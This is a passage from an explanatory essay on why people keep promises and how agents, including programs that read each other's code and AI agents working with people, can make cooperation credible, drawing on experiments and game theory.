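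This motive disappears if Ben is about to sell his farm. It may never arise if both farmers know years ahead which harvest will be their last together. Ben has no reason to help in the last year, so Anna won't help him that year, whatever he did the year before. He therefore has nothing to lose by letting her down in the second-to-last year, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year.

Experimenters can remove both motives by having strangers play a game once, anonymously and without penalties, yet people still keep many of their promises. Vanberg's *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (2008) cites several studies in which talking before a game, and especially exchanging promises, greatly increased cooperation. One is David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of social dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992.

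### Guilt about disappointing people

In *Promises and Partnership*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2006) studied a situation much like Anna's in August. Students were paired, and one, the truster, decided whether to rely on her partner. If she didn't, each got $5. If she did, the partner could take $14 and leave her with nothing, or cooperate by taking $10 and having a die rolled for her. She then got $12 unless the die came up one, so she received $10 on average when he cooperated. A truster who got nothing could not tell whether her partner had been selfish or she had been unlucky.

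Without messages, 44% of 45 partners cooperated. When partners could first send the truster a written message, 67% of 42 cooperated. In another version, where each player got $7 instead of $5 if the truster didn't rely on the partner, messages from partners raised cooperation from 25% of 48 partners to 49% of 49. Messages from the truster to the partner had no such effect.

Promises made most of the difference. Across the two versions in which partners could write, 79% of the 48 who promised to cooperate did so, compared with 33% of the 43 who sent some other message or none. Of the trusters who received a promise, 79% relied on their partner, compared with 37% of the others. They were right to treat the two groups differently in the $7 version, where relying on a partner paid off only if he cooperated with a probability above 0.7. There, 83% of the partners who had promised cooperated, compared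 with only 16% of the rest. Some of this gap may exist because people who already meant to cooperate were more willing to promise, but even then a promise is good evidence that a partner will cooperate.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain these results by guilt aversion, the idea that people feel guilty when they give others less than those others expected. Let τ be the partner's estimate of how likely the truster thought he was to cooperate. She then expected to get 10τ dollars, so keeping the money disappoints her by that amount. If γ measures how sensitive he is to guilt, keeping the money is worth this much to him:

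14 − γ × 10τ

Cooperating is worth 10 to the partner, so he cooperates if γτ is above 0.4. Suppose his γ is 0.6. If he thinks the truster gave him a 50% chance of cooperating, keeping the money is worth 11 to him, so he keeps it. If he thinks his promise raised her confidence to 80%, keeping the money is worth only 9.2, so he cooperates. On this theory, a promise changes what he wants to do by changing what he thinks she expects, so it can be credible because she believes it.

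Partners who cooperated did think that trusters expected more cooperation. In the $5 version with messages from partners, they guessed that trusters put the rate of cooperation at 73% on average, while partners who kept the money guessed 45%.

*Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment with a double-blind procedure, which gave results statistically indistinguishable from the original ones. The procedure was designed to remove the concern that partners were protecting their reputation with the experimenters, who could see what they chose in the original experiment. Reputation could still matter outside the laboratory, because people who learned to keep promises where their reputation was at stake may go on doing so out of habit where it isn't.

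### Keeping one's word

Vanberg saw another problem. A partner who intends to cooperate for a different reason, such as fairness, may assume that the truster expects him to. His intention to cooperate would then explain his high guess about her expectations, rather than the reverse. A promise also changes two things at once, because he has given his word and she now expects more.

To separate the two, Vanberg had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs by computer in each of eight rounds. Both members of a pair could exchange promises before the computer picked one of them to decide how to divide the money. The choice was the same as in Charness and Dufwenberg's game, but in euros. Before the decision, Vanberg switched half of the pairs, so the person deciding faced someone new and could read that person's earlier chat. Recipients never learned whether there had been a switch, so those who had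 received a promise expected about the same whether the decision was made by the person who had promised or by a stranger.

If people cooperate to avoid disappointing expectations, it shouldn't matter who made the promise. It mattered a great deal.

| Situation of the person deciding | Estimate of the recipient's confidence (0 to 1) | Cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| Had made a promise to this recipient | 0.80 | 73% |
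| Had made a promise to someone else, and this recipient had a stranger's promise | 0.76 | 54% |
| Had made a promise to someone else, and this recipient had no promise | 0.62 | 52% |
| Had chatted with this recipient without making a promise | 0.60 | 52% |

The difference in estimated confidence between the top two rows is small and could be due to chance, but cooperation fell from 73% to 54%. When the recipient was someone new, a stranger's promise clearly raised the estimate, from 0.62 to 0.76, yet cooperation was about the same. Vanberg concludes that people prefer to keep their own word. They may still do it to avoid guilt, but the guilt comes from breaking the promise, not from the other person's disappointment.

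Charness and Dufwenberg had argued against a similar idea, that people simply dislike lying. They pointed out that poker players bluff without guilt because everyone at the table expects it. This is a good point about lying in general, but players who bluff give nobody an assurance, so the example is weak evidence about promises.

Ederer and Stremitzer object that Vanberg tested only expectations that someone else had raised. People may care about disappointing a person only if their own promise raised that person's hopes. To test this, they had 280 students in Los Angeles play a game in which one player could write to the other and then give the other as much as $12, at a personal cost of up to $4. After the recipient had agreed to play, both learned whether the probability that the giver would be able to give was 5/6, with a reliable device, or 1/6, with an unreliable one. Only the giver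 then found out whether giving was possible.

A giver who could give therefore faced a recipient who had reason to be hopeful or resigned, depending on the device, even though the promise was the same. Givers who had promised gave $7.08 on average with the reliable device and $6.48 with the unreliable one. Among givers who had made no promise, the device made no significant difference. Each giver made both decisions, which may have encouraged some to vary their answers, but Ederer and Stremitzer mention similar results from a study in which each person made only one.

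Recipients' expectations had a real but small effect on what promisers gave. A recipient who assumed that givers would pay in full whenever possible would expect $10 on average with the reliable device and $2 with the unreliable one, but the amount promisers gave differed by only 60 cents. Givers who had promised gave about $2 more than those who hadn't, though that gap also reflects differences between people who make promises and people who don't.

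In *Promises, Expectations & Causation*, Di Bartolomeo, Dufwenberg and colleagues (2018) tried to vary promises and expectations in one experiment. Dufwenberg had helped propose the guilt explanation in 2006. They repeated Vanberg's game with 192 students in Rome and announced that the chance of a switch of partners was either 25% or 75%. Recipients who had a promise were more confident when a switch was unlikely, and the people deciding knew this. But when people still faced the person they had promised, they kept their promise 51% of the time when expectations were high and 58% when they were low, a difference that could be due to chance. Expectations therefore did not seem to affect whether people kept their own promises.

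The evidence for a preference for keeping one's word was mixed. When a switch of partners was likely, people kept 58% of their own promises and 28% of the promises someone else had made to their new partner. When a switch was unlikely, the figures were close, at 51% and 47%, although the 47% is based on only 47 decisions.

These findings conflict less than they seem to. In Rome, changing the odds of a switch raised recipients' estimated confidence only from 0.65 to 0.80. If Ederer and Stremitzer's much larger change had an effect of 60 cents, the effect in Rome could easily have been too small to detect. Overall, the experiments suggest that having made a promise usually matters more than what the other person expects, though expectations may add a little. *Promises, expectations, and social cooperation* (Mischkowski, Stone and Stremitzer, 2019) likewise found that people feel a duty to keep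 promises whatever the recipient expects, and lists this duty as one of three motives.

Schwartz, Spires and Young (2018), in *Why do people keep their promises?*, had people write promises and then delivered only some of them. A promise affected its author's behaviour only if it reached the other person, so the preference for keeping promises isn't just a wish to be consistent. The result also fits commitment in the strict sense, in which a note from Ben that Anna never finds doesn't commit him to anything. In a second experiment, some promises arrived only after the recipient had decided whether to trust the author. These late promises still affected the author's behaviour, though less than promises that arrived in time. People therefore don't keep promises only to reciprocate the trust that those promises won them.

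### The need to belong

Fernandez-Castro and Pacherie think that the most basic reason people keep commitments is the need to belong, a need to be close to others and form lasting bonds with them, which breaking a commitment would endanger. They agree that reputation and emotions such as guilt also play a part, but give two arguments that the need to belong is more basic. Children seek closeness to others long before they manage their reputation or show social emotions. The need to belong also helps explain why people care about their reputation in the first place.

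The argument from development shows that the need to belong appears first in life, but adults could have acquired other motives that now work without it. The second argument is stronger, because someone who did not want other people's company would have less reason to mind their disapproval. Even so, a farmer might look after his reputation only because he needs help with his corn.

The promise experiments are a hard test for this view, since the players were strangers who would never knowingly meet again. If a short chat is enough to make people want to get on with someone, as a defender could argue, they should treat a partner they have chatted with better than a new one, even without a promise. That didn't happen in Jena, where players who had made no promise cooperated 52% of the time with the person they had talked to and 54% to 56% of the time with someone new. In Rome, players did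 favour the person they had talked to, with 27% cooperating, compared with 15% for a new partner who had no promise either, although the lower figure is based on only 26 decisions. We can't infer much from either result about friends, relatives or neighbours, where the need to belong should matter most.

### What a partner does

People can also feel committed without having promised anything, as Polly felt committed to Pam. Several experiments have investigated what a partner can do to strengthen this feeling.

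In *The Compass of Commitment*, Kaufmann, Fanghella and Michael (2025) cite work by Marcell Székely and John Michael showing that people persist longer in a joint activity when their partner has put effort into it. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the effort signals to people that their partner is relying on them. This behavioural result agrees with what people imagined when they read about Pam climbing the stairs.

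Close coordination is another reason people believe in others' commitments. *Observing joint action* reports four video experiments in which observers expected closely coordinated agents to resist temptation. Michael and colleagues measured only the observers' judgements, so the results are evidence about whether people believe in a commitment, not whether anyone keeps it. Someone in Anna's position has to make this kind of judgement.

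McEllin, Felber and Michael (2022), in *The fruits of our labour*, measured behaviour and asked why coordination might have this effect. One possibility is that partners who coordinate well act alike, which might make them feel close. Another is that coordinating well usually requires them to adjust to each other, which takes effort. McEllin and colleagues separated these possibilities by changing what people believed about a partner who failed to adjust.

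In their first experiment, 56 people tried to drum in time with two partners in another room. The same assistant played both partners, but could hear the participant only when playing one of them, and so stayed out of time when playing the other. The experimenters told half of the participants that both partners could hear them, which made the partner who stayed out of time seem not to bother. They told the other half that neither partner could hear them, which gave that partner an excuse.

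Participants then earned points for each partner by tapping a space bar to charge a battery on the screen. The tapping was dull and became harder as the battery filled, and participants could stop whenever they liked. A second experiment, with 52 people, replaced drumming with choosing matching striped patterns. The two partners were computer programs, and one of them usually picked the pattern that the participant could easily tell apart from the others. Again, half of the participants believed that their partners could see what would be easy for them.

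| Average number of taps for a partner who | Believed the partner could adapt | Believed the partner couldn't |
|---|---|---|
| Drummed in time | 256 | 235 |
| Drummed out of time | 203 | 217 |
| Chose easy patterns | 272 | 262 |
| Chose hard patterns | 206 | 254 |

In both experiments, the gap between the two partners was larger when participants thought the unhelpful one could have done better. The drummers were about equally out of time in both groups, so similarity alone can't explain the larger gap. Similarity did seem to play some part in the first experiment, where participants tapped more for the partner who kept time even if they believed neither partner could hear them.

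McEllin and colleagues conclude that people feel committed to partners who are willing to make an effort for them. But in their second experiment, participants may mostly have been withdrawing effort from partners who had made none. They tapped only 10 more times for a partner who seemed considerate than for one who helped by luck, but 48 fewer times for a partner who seemed inconsiderate than for one who had no choice. These comparisons are uncertain because they are between different groups of people.

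Tapping also may not measure commitment. The joint task was over, no one had promised anything, and participants had no particular reason to think that their partners were counting on the points. They might have been repaying a debt, which is one way McEllin and colleagues describe it. Feelings of debt still matter for Hume's farmers, although the story leaves them out. If Anna works hard on Ben's harvest in August, he may feel in September that he owes her the same.

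### Gritted teeth and absorption

In Hume's story, helping is also nothing but a burden. Kaufmann and colleagues distinguish two ways people persist. In gritted-teeth commitment, they are bored or tempted and force themselves to continue, like a swimmer who concentrates on pace and breathing to ignore the wish to get out. In engaged commitment, they are so absorbed that they don't notice temptations, like a musician who loses track of time. Most activities fall somewhere in between. Kaufmann and colleagues offer the distinction to generate hypotheses, and most of the studies they draw on are about how individuals control their attention, not how they keep promises.

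If Ben enjoys bringing in corn with Anna, he may turn up without having promised to. But in July she can't easily count on him still enjoying it in September, when a wet week could put him off. A promise is most useful to her if it would keep him working through that week even though he disliked it.

People can move between absorption and effort. Kaufmann and colleagues imagine two researchers, Athena and Jonas, who start a long project with enthusiasm. After years of repetitive data collection, Jonas carries on mainly because he needs the publication. They can help each other by recalling why the project matters and by taking turns at the tedious parts. In another version, they begin out of duty and become absorbed once they see how their results could be used. Kaufmann and colleagues think effort and absorption might exclude each other, but that effort might also lead to absorption by directing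 attention to the more rewarding parts of a task.

Researchers disagree about whether avoiding a temptation counts as self-control or only resisting it does. To someone relying on another person, avoidance may be the better sign that the person will keep a commitment, because it happens earlier and is easier to see. If Ben turns down an invitation to the coast for the week he has promised to help with Anna's harvest, she has some evidence beforehand that he will come, even though she can't see his resolve.

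Such signs are valuable because promises alone leave Anna with a close decision. She should help Ben if he is as reliable as the average person who had made a promise to their partner in Jena (p = 0.73), but not if he is only as reliable as those in Rome (p between 0.51 and 0.58). She also needs to know what kind of person Ben is, because individuals can differ greatly from these averages. Ederer and Stremitzer estimate that slightly less than half of their participants were unmoved by the thought of disappointing someone, while the rest varied widely in how much they minded.

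## Cooperation between agents that can detect each other's dispositions

If Anna could tell in July that Ben was the kind of person who returns help, she would help him in August. He would lose 2 by returning the help in September, but he would already have gained 3 from Anna's help. If she could tell that he wasn't that kind of person, she wouldn't help him and he would gain nothing. Ben can therefore end up better off by being someone who doesn't always do what is best for himself, as long as Anna can tell.

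The philosopher David Gauthier built a theory of morality on this idea in his 1986 book *Morals by Agreement*. He wanted to show that people who care only about their own goals have reason to keep their agreements, even when they could break them without being punished.

### The constrained maximiser

Gauthier contrasts two kinds of people. A straightforward maximiser keeps an agreement only if, when the time comes, nothing else would gain her more. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements even when breaking them would gain her more, but only with people she expects to keep them too. Mintoff (1993) explains in *Rational Intention, Rational Action* that a constrained maximiser compares what she can expect from cooperating, given how likely the others are to cooperate, with what she would get if nobody cooperated, rather than with what she would get by defecting.

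In the prisoner's dilemma, Anna and Ben get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If Anna is a constrained maximiser and thinks Ben will cooperate with probability s, her expected payoff from cooperating is 3s, so she cooperates if s is above 1/3. A straightforward maximiser would defect regardless of s.

Which disposition serves people better depends on how well they can read each other. Esmaeili (2021), in *Prisoner's Dilemma in Maximization constrained*, sets out Gauthier's argument for the extreme cases. If nobody could detect anyone's disposition, straightforward maximisers would do better, because they would exploit every cooperator they met. If everyone's disposition were plain to see, straightforward maximisers could not exploit anyone, and only constrained maximisers would enjoy the benefits of cooperation. Gauthier thinks real people are "translucent", meaning that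 others can detect their dispositions more accurately than by guessing, but not with certainty.

### How accurate recognition has to be

Gauthier works out what translucent people should do. He sets the payoff for exploiting a partner at 1 and the payoff for being exploited at 0. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3. From here on, "cooperators" are constrained maximisers and "defectors" are straightforward maximisers. People meet at random, and three probabilities matter:

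- r is the share of cooperators in the population.
- p is the probability that two cooperators who meet recognise each other, and so cooperate.
- q is the probability that a cooperator who meets a defector takes him for a cooperator, and so lets him exploit her.

In all other meetings both people defect and get 1/3. A cooperator gains an extra 1/3 when she and another cooperator recognise each other, which happens with probability rp. She loses 1/3 when a defector fools her, which happens with probability (1 − r)q. On average she gets:

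1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3

A defector gains an extra 2/3 when he fools a cooperator, which happens with probability rq. On average he gets:

1/3 + 2rq/3

The cooperator does better if rp − (1 − r)q is greater than 2rq. Moving the terms with q to one side gives rp > (1 + r)q, and dividing by rq gives Gauthier's condition for these payoffs:

p/q > (r + 1)/r

| Share of cooperators (r) | p/q must exceed | If p is 0.8, q must be below |
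|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 | 0.07 |
| 25% | 5 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.27 |
| 75% | 2.33 | 0.34 |
| 90% | 2.11 | 0.38 |

Even if nearly everyone is a cooperator, cooperators must be more than twice as likely to recognise each other as to be fooled by a defector. If they are rare, they must be very hard to fool, because they seldom meet another cooperator. The condition explains how cooperation could last once it was common much better than how it could begin.

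Gauthier leaves out the possibility that a cooperator mistakes another cooperator for a defector and exploits her by accident. Franssen (1994) adds it to the argument in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*. With the payoffs used here, this mistake slightly favours cooperators, since the two of them get 1 and 0, an average of 1/2, when mutual defection would have given them 1/3 each.

Franssen's more serious objection is that the argument applies to one person joining a population that follows fixed rules, not to a population in which everyone is choosing. If everyone chooses, r depends on what they choose. Suppose p/q is 2.5. The condition then holds only if r is above 2/3, so being a cooperator is better if more than two thirds of the others are cooperators, and being a defector is better if fewer are. Choosing a disposition is then like choosing whether to hunt stag, and people could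 all end up as cooperators or all as defectors.

### Seeming trustworthy and being trustworthy

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, points out that it would be even better to seem trustworthy while being ready to break any promise that became a burden. Gauthier replies that people are too translucent to do this, because their real intentions would sometimes show while they were negotiating.

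This reply may be true of most people, but it gives a skilled deceiver no reason to be honest. Suppose half the population are cooperators, p is 0.8 and the average defector fools a cooperator with probability 0.2. Being a cooperator is then worth about 0.43, and being an average defector is worth 0.40. If Ben can fool cooperators half the time, being a defector is worth 0.50 to him.

Parfit also denies that it must be rational to act on a disposition just because it is rational to have it. Gauthier holds that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the person who has it. But Ben's trustworthiness benefits him in July, when Anna is deciding whether to help him. In September it only makes him worse off, unless he is negotiating another agreement at the time, so he would do best to lose it just long enough to stay at home.

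Whether Ben's help in September would be rational doesn't matter to Anna, as long as he gives it. But Parfit's point still matters to her, because if Ben could shed his trustworthiness once his corn was in the barn, she could infer little about September from seeing it in July. She needs to detect a lasting trait that he can't easily change.

### Emotions that are hard to fake

The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions within Reason* (1988) that emotions help people detect each other's dispositions. Sympathy and the guilt that keeps people honest when nobody would find out both tend to show in the face, voice and posture, partly through muscles that few people can control at will. Others can therefore choose partners who have these feelings. On this view, people give up something each time guilt keeps them honest, but they benefit because others are more willing to deal with them.

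Frank doesn't expect defectors to disappear, because checking people's sincerity takes effort. Suppose two cooperators who meet get 4 each, and a cooperator who meets a defector gets 0. A cooperator can always find another by checking carefully, but the effort takes 1 off her payoff and leaves her with 3. If she trusts everyone, she gets 4r on average, where r is the share of cooperators in the population, so she should check only if r is below 3/4. Defectors prosper when r is above 3/4, because cooperators stop checking, but they find no one to exploit once r falls below it and checking resumes. The population therefore settles at about three cooperators in four.

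In 1993 Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan tested whether people can recognise cooperators. Groups of three strangers talked for up to half an hour and then separated. Each person played a single prisoner's dilemma for money with each of the other two and predicted what they would do. About 74% of the choices were cooperative. Participants were right 81% of the time when they predicted cooperation and 57% of the time when they predicted defection, although only 26% of the choices were defections.

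Participants clearly learned something from talking, but they may not have learned about each other's lasting character. Some groups could exchange promises, and even a written promise is good evidence that someone will cooperate. A friendly conversation could also have made Ben want to cooperate with Anna and led her to expect it, even though he might have cheated someone he found dull.

These predictions would also not have been accurate enough for Gauthier. The percentages imply that participants recognised about 89% of cooperators but also mistook about 60% of defectors for cooperators. If the two members of a pair judge each other independently, p is about 0.89 × 0.89, or 0.79, and p/q is about 1.3. With 74% cooperators, the ratio has to exceed 2.4, so someone as hard to read as the average participant would have done better as a defector, at least if people had to play with whomever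 they met. Frank's cooperators have an advantage because they can choose their partners and avoid anyone they doubt.

Later studies also found that people are better than chance at predicting whether others will cooperate, but far from reliable. *We can see inside* (Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay, 2016) reported three similar studies and pooled them with two earlier ones. People who knew when they talked that they would play a prisoner's dilemma could predict each other's choices with above-chance accuracy. *Can Observers Predict Trustworthiness?* (Belot, Bhaskar and van de Ven, 2012) asked people to watch contestants play a prisoner's dilemma on a television show. On average, viewers rated eventual cooperators only 7 percentage points more likely to cooperate than eventual defectors. They correctly expected more cooperation from contestants who volunteered a promise.

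In a 2012 study by David DeSteno and colleagues, people who had talked face to face predicted each other's behaviour in a money game more accurately than people who had typed messages. The researchers traced this to a set of gestures: leaning away, crossing the arms, and touching the hands and face. When a robot made the same gestures, people trusted it less. The robot had no intention of cheating, so people evidently respond to these cues even when they don't reflect such an intention. Frank's theory needs cues that defectors can't suppress or imitate, and nobody has shown that these gestures meet that requirement.

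### Programs that read each other's code

Recognition could be perfect if the players were computer programs that could read each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered a game in which each player writes a program to play a single prisoner's dilemma, and each program receives the text of the other before it moves. Suppose Anna submits this one:

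1. Compare the other program's text with this program's text.
2. If the two are identical, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

If Ben submits the same program, both cooperate and get 3. If he submits anything else, the texts differ, so Anna's program defects and he gets at most 1. He therefore can't gain by changing his program, and neither can she. In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which nobody gains by changing their own choice, so Tennenholtz called this a program equilibrium. Cooperation here doesn't depend on fines, reputation or a second round.

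The credibility problem disappears too, because Ben's program fixes what he will do, whereas he could go back on an intention. This holds only if the text Anna's program reads is the text that runs.

But comparing texts is a fragile way to recognise a cooperator. If Ben's copy has an extra space or a different variable name, both programs defect, although they follow the same rule. Two programmers who had never been in touch would almost certainly write different texts.

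It seems better for each program to work out what the other will do. A simple way is to run the other program and copy its move. But if both programs do this, Anna's runs Ben's, which runs Anna's, and so on without end. If one program copies its opponent's move and the other plays the opposite of its opponent's move, no pair of moves can satisfy both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes programs by the philosopher Peter Danielson that approximate constrained maximisation closely enough to cooperate with copies of themselves. They still can't play against every possible program without getting stuck.

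In *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019), Caspar Oesterheld repaired the copying program by making it cooperate unconditionally with a small probability, say 0.1. Otherwise, it simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one program cooperates without running another simulation, which takes ten steps on average. Each program back up the chain then copies that move, so both players cooperate.

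The two programs' texts don't have to match, because only the other program's behaviour matters. A program that always defects against Oesterheld's program averages 1.4, because it gets 5 on the one occasion in ten when Oesterheld's program cooperates anyway, and 1 otherwise. It could get 3 by cooperating. In 2014, Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and others published an earlier solution, which used programs that cooperate if they can prove mathematically that the other will cooperate. Such programs can cooperate with each other even if their code differs, but searching for proofs takes far more computation.

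Danielson's work also casts doubt on whether constrained maximisation is the best disposition. Another of his programs, the reciprocal cooperator, cooperates only if the other program's cooperation depends on its own. It does as well as the constrained maximiser against constrained maximisers, reciprocal cooperators and programs that always defect. Against a program that always cooperates, the constrained maximiser cooperates and gets 3, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 5. So when dispositions are visible and some agents would cooperate with anyone, agents that exploit them do better than those that don't, which is hard to reconcile with Gauthier's claim to have derived morality from self-interest.

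### Predicting first and committing when unsure

People can't read each other's code, but they can combine an imperfect prediction with a commitment. The Anh Han, Francisco Santos, Tom Lenaerts and Luís Moniz Pereira (2015) studied this combination in *Synergy between intention recognition and commitments in cooperation dilemmas*. In their model, members of a population play one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and strategies that earn more tend to spread.

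Before a game, a player can propose a commitment and pay the cost of arranging it. A partner who accepts and then defects has to pay compensation. If the compensation is large enough and the arrangement cost low enough, proposing commitments supports cooperation. But it also attracts free-riders, who never pay to arrange a commitment themselves, cooperate if someone else does, and defect if nobody does.

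Han and colleagues added players who first predict what their partner intends. If they are confident enough in the prediction, they act on it, cooperating with partners they expect to cooperate and defecting against those they expect to defect. Otherwise, they propose a commitment. They therefore don't lose payoff by arranging commitments with partners who would have cooperated anyway.

With the usual payoffs, suppose that arranging a commitment reduces Anna's payoff by 0.5 and guarantees that Ben will cooperate. If she cooperates too, she gets 2.5. If she cooperates without a commitment and he does so with probability s, she gets 3s on average, so she should arrange the commitment if s is below 5/6. If arranging it reduces her payoff by only 0.1, she should do so unless she is at least about 97% sure that Ben will cooperate without it.

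In the model, cooperation was most successful when players required an intermediate level of confidence before relying on a prediction. If they required very little, defectors exploited their mistakes. If they required near certainty, they arranged commitments they didn't need, which lowered their payoffs. The advantage also depended on how accurate the predictions were. These results come from simulated populations with a fixed set of strategies, so they are not evidence about how people behave. But they show how mindreading and commitment can complement each other. Players can rely on a prediction when they are confident in it, and otherwise arrange a commitment, which is more reliable but lowers their payoff.

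### Choosing under a prediction

So far Anna has been predicting Ben. It may also matter to her that Ben is predicting her. *Translucent Players* (2016) gives a condition under which this makes it rational to cooperate. Cooperating costs a player c and gives the partner b. Suppose Anna intends to cooperate and thinks Ben will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she decided to defect, he would notice with probability α and defect too. Cooperating is then worth βb − c to her, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb. She should cooperate if:

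αβb > c

If b is 4, c is 1 and β is 0.5, she should cooperate if she thinks Ben has more than an even chance of noticing. If α is zero, she should always defect, as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma. The condition depends on what she believes, so she may cooperate because she overestimates Ben's ability to read her. Many people seem to make this mistake. In experiments from 1998, Gilovich and two colleagues found that people who told lies overestimated how many listeners would detect the lies.

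It is less clear what Anna should do if Ben makes his prediction before she decides and can't change his move afterwards. Philosophers call this Newcomb's problem. A player can take only a closed box, or take both it and an open box with a thousand dollars in it. A reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if he predicted that the player would take only that box, and nothing if he predicted that the player would take both. Whatever is in the closed box, taking both yields a thousand dollars more. Yet people who take only the closed box usually find a million dollars in it, while people who take both usually find it empty.

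As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, two players whose choices tend to match are in the same position. If Anna thinks Ben's move will match hers with probability a, her average payoff is 3a if she cooperates and 5 − 4a if she defects, so cooperating looks better when a is above 5/7. The opposing argument is that Ben has already moved, so she can only lose by cooperating. Philosophers still disagree about which argument is right. Gauthier's argument doesn't depend on the answer, because a lasting disposition exists before anyone detects it and helps cause the prediction.

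Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, turned the problem into an experiment. Box A always held $1. Box B held $3 if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Other participants learned that a random device had filled Box B. Naito and Shirado told everyone that their choice could no longer change what was in the box. They also presented similar problems as stories. In one, a job candidate must decide whether to turn down an interview, knowing that another company may have made its offer only if it predicted that they would turn the interview down.

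| Task | Who or what decided the outcome | Chose only Box B, or the equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes, 200 people | Random wheel | 26% |
| Boxes, 200 people | AI prediction | 41% |
| Boxes, 601 people | Random generator | 15% |
| Boxes, 601 people | AI prediction | 42% to 45% |
| Stories, 303 people | No prediction | 11% |
| Stories, 303 people | AI prediction | 27% |
| Stories, 303 people | Human expert's prediction | 37% |

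Many people gave up a guaranteed dollar because they believed an AI had predicted their choice. Chatting with the AI beforehand made no difference, and the stories suggest that a human expert has at least as much influence. The AI never predicted anything; in the first experiment, the program always put $3 in Box B, so everyone who took only that box got $3 instead of $4.

Naito and Shirado suggest that these participants treated their own choice as evidence of what the AI had predicted. Participants' comments fit this explanation, but their estimates of the AI's accuracy don't fully fit it. On this reasoning, taking only Box B looks better only if the AI is right more than two thirds of the time. In the second experiment, participants who faced the AI expected it to be right about 62% of the time on average, and the estimates of those who took one box did not differ significantly from those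 of participants who took both. Some people may have felt bound by the prediction without working out whether it was accurate enough to matter.

In a final experiment, 201 people made the choice five times and learned the result each time. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, anyone who took only Box B got nothing. The share who took only Box B fell, but was still 31% in the last round. As more people took both boxes, the AI's predictions became more accurate even though they never changed.

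None of this involved a partner, so it doesn't show that people cooperate more when they believe someone has predicted their behaviour. Naito and Shirado think prediction could either support or undermine cooperation, depending on which behaviour people come to expect. If Anna believed that a machine had told Ben she would cooperate, she might feel bound to do so, or she might see a chance to exploit him. An experiment to test this would have to replace the boxes with a prisoner's dilemma.

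### Threats

If an agent can commit itself and others can detect its dispositions, it can make its threats as credible as its promises. Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can each see what the other is disposed to do. One becomes a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out threats, and tries to enslave the other by threatening to set off a bomb. The other can stay free only by becoming a threat-ignorer. This works until the first, in a careless moment, threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The other ignores the threat, the first carries it out, and both die.

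Gauthier's early view implied that it was rational to ignore even this threat, because each disposition was worth having for a time, and he once accepted that conclusion. He later held that people needn't stick to a disposition they know has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit answers that the threat-ignorer's disposition may have saved his life years before, in which case the revised view still implies that he should refuse to hand over the coconut. Gauthier could avoid this result by requiring the disposition to be useful at the moment of acting, but then he could no longer defend keeping a promise that had become a pure burden. If a theory makes it rational to keep every such promise, it is hard to explain why it isn't also rational to carry out every useful threat.

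Players can also use programs to make threats. Suppose Anna submits her program first and can't change it. If Ben's program always cooperates, hers will cooperate 40% of the time and defect 60% of the time. If his does anything else, hers will always defect. Ben reads her program and sees that he will get 1.2 on average if he gives in and at most 1 if he doesn't. If he gives in, Anna gets 4.2 on average, more than the 3 she would get if both programs always cooperated.

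Gauthier saw a similar danger. As Esmaeili reports, he distinguishes broadly compliant people, who accept any deal that is better for them than no cooperation, from narrowly compliant people, who accept only deals that are nearly fair. People who can recognise someone as broadly compliant will offer them as little as possible, so Gauthier concludes that a constrained maximiser should be narrowly compliant. If Anna knew before writing her program that Ben would turn down any offer below 3, she would have no reason to make her demand, but if she found out only after submitting it, they would get 1 each.

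## Must artificial agents model people's mental states to coordinate with them?

An artificial agent that cooks or carries furniture with someone needs to predict what that person will do. A computer program can predict what another program will do by running it, but it can't run a person. Many researchers think the agent should instead work out what its partner believes and wants.

The claim that artificial agents must model people's mental states could mean that no agent can coordinate with people without doing so. It could also mean that such modelling is sufficient for coordination, or only that it helps with some tasks. The answer may also differ between social states, which are the mental and relational states that matter in dealing with a person, such as their goals, beliefs (including those about the agent), feelings and expectations. For example, a robot that hands a mechanic his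 tools needs to know which one he wants next, but it may not need to know what he thinks of robots.

A partner model is an agent's internal estimate of what its partner will do. It can include an account of the partner's mental states, but it doesn't have to.

### The argument for necessity

Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, describe research at Meta and hold that agents need to understand the user's "mental world model". Saad, Murukannaiah and Singh (2025), in *Theory of Mind in Action*, argue that collaborators have to interpret incomplete and ambiguous instructions, which presupposes some understanding of the other person's mental state. The general argument runs roughly as follows:

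1. To coordinate with a person, an agent has to anticipate what the person will do.
2. What people do depends on what they want and believe, including what they believe about the agent.
3. An agent can reliably anticipate such conduct only by representing those mental states.
4. So an agent that coordinates with people has to represent their mental states.

The second premise is hard to deny, but the third doesn't follow from it. The weather depends on how molecules move, yet forecasters can predict it without tracking them. Similarly, an agent might learn that flushed runners who fill a glass usually drink from it, without representing thirst. Borg would reply that such regularities fail in new cases. Researchers can test this by giving an agent an unfamiliar partner or task. The first premise is also doubtful, because two people can sometimes coordinate when only one anticipates the other.

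The argument is most convincing for goals. In one of Saad and colleagues' scenarios, a simulated person walks up to a red door and says, "Can you get the red key?" The gem the person wants is behind a red door and then a yellow one. A literal-minded agent fetches only the red key, while a more helpful one also fetches the yellow key. Across 20 scenarios, agents using the language models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 identified the person's goal about as well as 52 human participants, as long as the agents' instructions included seven worked examples of the reasoning. With more general instructions, GPT-4o did much worse.

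An agent could also ask which gem the person wants. It would then not need to infer the goal, but it would still need to represent the goal to know which keys to bring.

### Learning to cook with strangers

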